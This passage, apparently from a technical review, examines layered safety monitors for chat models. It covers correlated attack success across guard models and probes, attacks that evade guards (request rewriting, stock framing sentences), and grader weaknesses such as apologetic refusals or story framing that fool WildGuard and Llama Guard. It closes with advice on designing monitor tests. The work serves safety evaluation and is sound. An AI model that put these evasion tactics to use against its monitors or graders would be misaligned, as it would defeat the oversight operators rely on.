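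Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, including a guard model, two activation probes and a filter for improbable text. They attacked each safeguard separately on the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which attacks succeeded. Among the six safeguards other than the guard model, pairwise correlations in attack success ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

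Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment neither shows that shared features cause safeguards to fail together nor rules it out. When they ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above that, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Some requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer, and controlling for this reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171.

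These correlations also can't be used directly in the formula, which applies when both monitors check the same prompt. Here, each safeguard was tested on prompts optimized against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all the safeguards on 800 shared prompts. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both always passed on Vicuna's reply.

The guard model's correlations with the others were at most 0.11, mainly because it blocked nearly everything. With the guard in place, surrounding a request with stock sentences succeeded only 3% of the time. Having a language model rewrite the request itself succeeded 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries. Testing only the first method would have made the guard look far more dependable.

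Measuring the safeguards separately also made the whole system look better than it was. Those measurements predicted that 47% of attacks would succeed against the six safeguards other than the guard, but 57% succeeded when the researchers attacked all six together. All seven together refused 83% of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard acting alone. Some safeguards change the model's input, which affects later ones. A second open model of similar size gave much the same result for the attacks, but its correlations were too unstable to interpret.

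Anthropic's results are more favourable to combining monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well. Karne's pairs of guards and probes gained almost nothing at a fixed false positive rate, so combining two kinds of monitor does not always help.

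### Guards as graders

Researchers also use guard models to score other models' replies, so a guard's shortcuts can distort research findings. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, uses WildGuard to label refusals both when building its training data and when measuring how often the trained model refuses. If WildGuard mislabels a certain style of reply, training can encourage that style and the evaluation will repeat the mistake.

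A classifier's reliance on refusal wording could greatly distort comparisons between chat models. The most effective refusal that Feng and colleagues inserted cut WildGuard's recall on harmful replies from 67% to about 30%. Suppose two models each give 100 such replies, and one always apologizes and refuses before helping anyway. WildGuard would flag about 30 of that model's replies and 67 of the other's. A researcher would conclude that the apologetic model was more than twice as safe, although both had provided the same help. Switching off the components behind the refusal shortcut would correct this comparison, but not one distorted by some other style.

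Other graders have different weaknesses. *Style Over Substance (2026)* tested graders by placing fixed text around unchanged replies. Presenting a harmful reply as university course material changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts to "safe", but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. A token refusal combined with a hypothetical framing changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The choice of grader can therefore affect which model looks safest.

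The overall style of a reply can also affect whether a grader recognizes it as harmful. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model retold replies as stories, which had almost no effect on human judgments. The share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's own grader, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Putting replies into bullet points slightly improved the graders' accuracy.

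The problem is worse when researchers compare attacks or defences, because these change the style of the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* points out that a new attack with a higher reported success rate may only be better at exploiting the grader. *The Tokens Strike Back (2026)* reports an extreme case. With one defence in place, an attack had a 33.3% success rate on the HarmBench measure, while WildGuard labelled 98.3% of the replies harmful. The defence had made the text very disfluent, so it is hard to tell which grader was more accurate.

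A grader's own refusal mechanism can also stop it from judging replies. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 replies, mostly replies to successful attacks. Counting those as safe would have lowered the reported success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. A second grader judged them instead, and one of the researchers labelled 618 replies by hand, including all the disputed ones. The main grader had caught only 69% of the replies that the researcher considered successful attacks. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined several models into a jury, which agreed better with people, but even the best jury remained sensitive to apologies and similar features.

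### What a test of a monitor should contain

A useful test changes meaning and wording separately and includes controls for the changes themselves.

| Part of the test | Example | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different meaning | Killing a process or a person | The verdict follows an alarming word |
| Same meaning, different wording | Blunt and indirect versions of a request | The verdict follows tone or explicitness |
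| Same change to harmless text | Typing errors in safe prompts | The monitor flags any altered text |
| Neutral insertion | A fact about Paris in place of a refusal | Any added text changes the verdict |
| Unseen dataset | A source that contributed no training data | The monitor relies on features of its sources |

The test needs both kinds of matched pair, because a monitor that flags everything would pass the second part and fail the first. People should check that the reworded versions ask for the same thing, and the test should score versions with an added pretext separately.

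Neutral text inserted as a control should match the suspicious text in length and position. Without such controls, Feng and colleagues might have overstated the very weak refusal shortcut in the two Nemotron guards.

The threshold should be set on harmless traffic like the operator's own and then kept fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their probes to flag 1% of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench. The test should therefore report false positives for each kind of harmless prompt, and recall on the requests that the chat model would answer.

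Small test sets can't confirm a low false positive rate. If a monitor flags none of n harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the 100 safe prompts in the Joint Research Centre's test, that limit is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

Monitors should be tested on data from people whose work was not used in training, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognizing one person's habits. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers only on attacks by such red-teamers. A test of combined monitors should record every monitor's verdict on the same prompts and include a run with no monitor, to separate attacks that the monitors stopped from attacks that would have failed anyway. On Alotaibi and Ahmed's second chat model, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack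 prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded.
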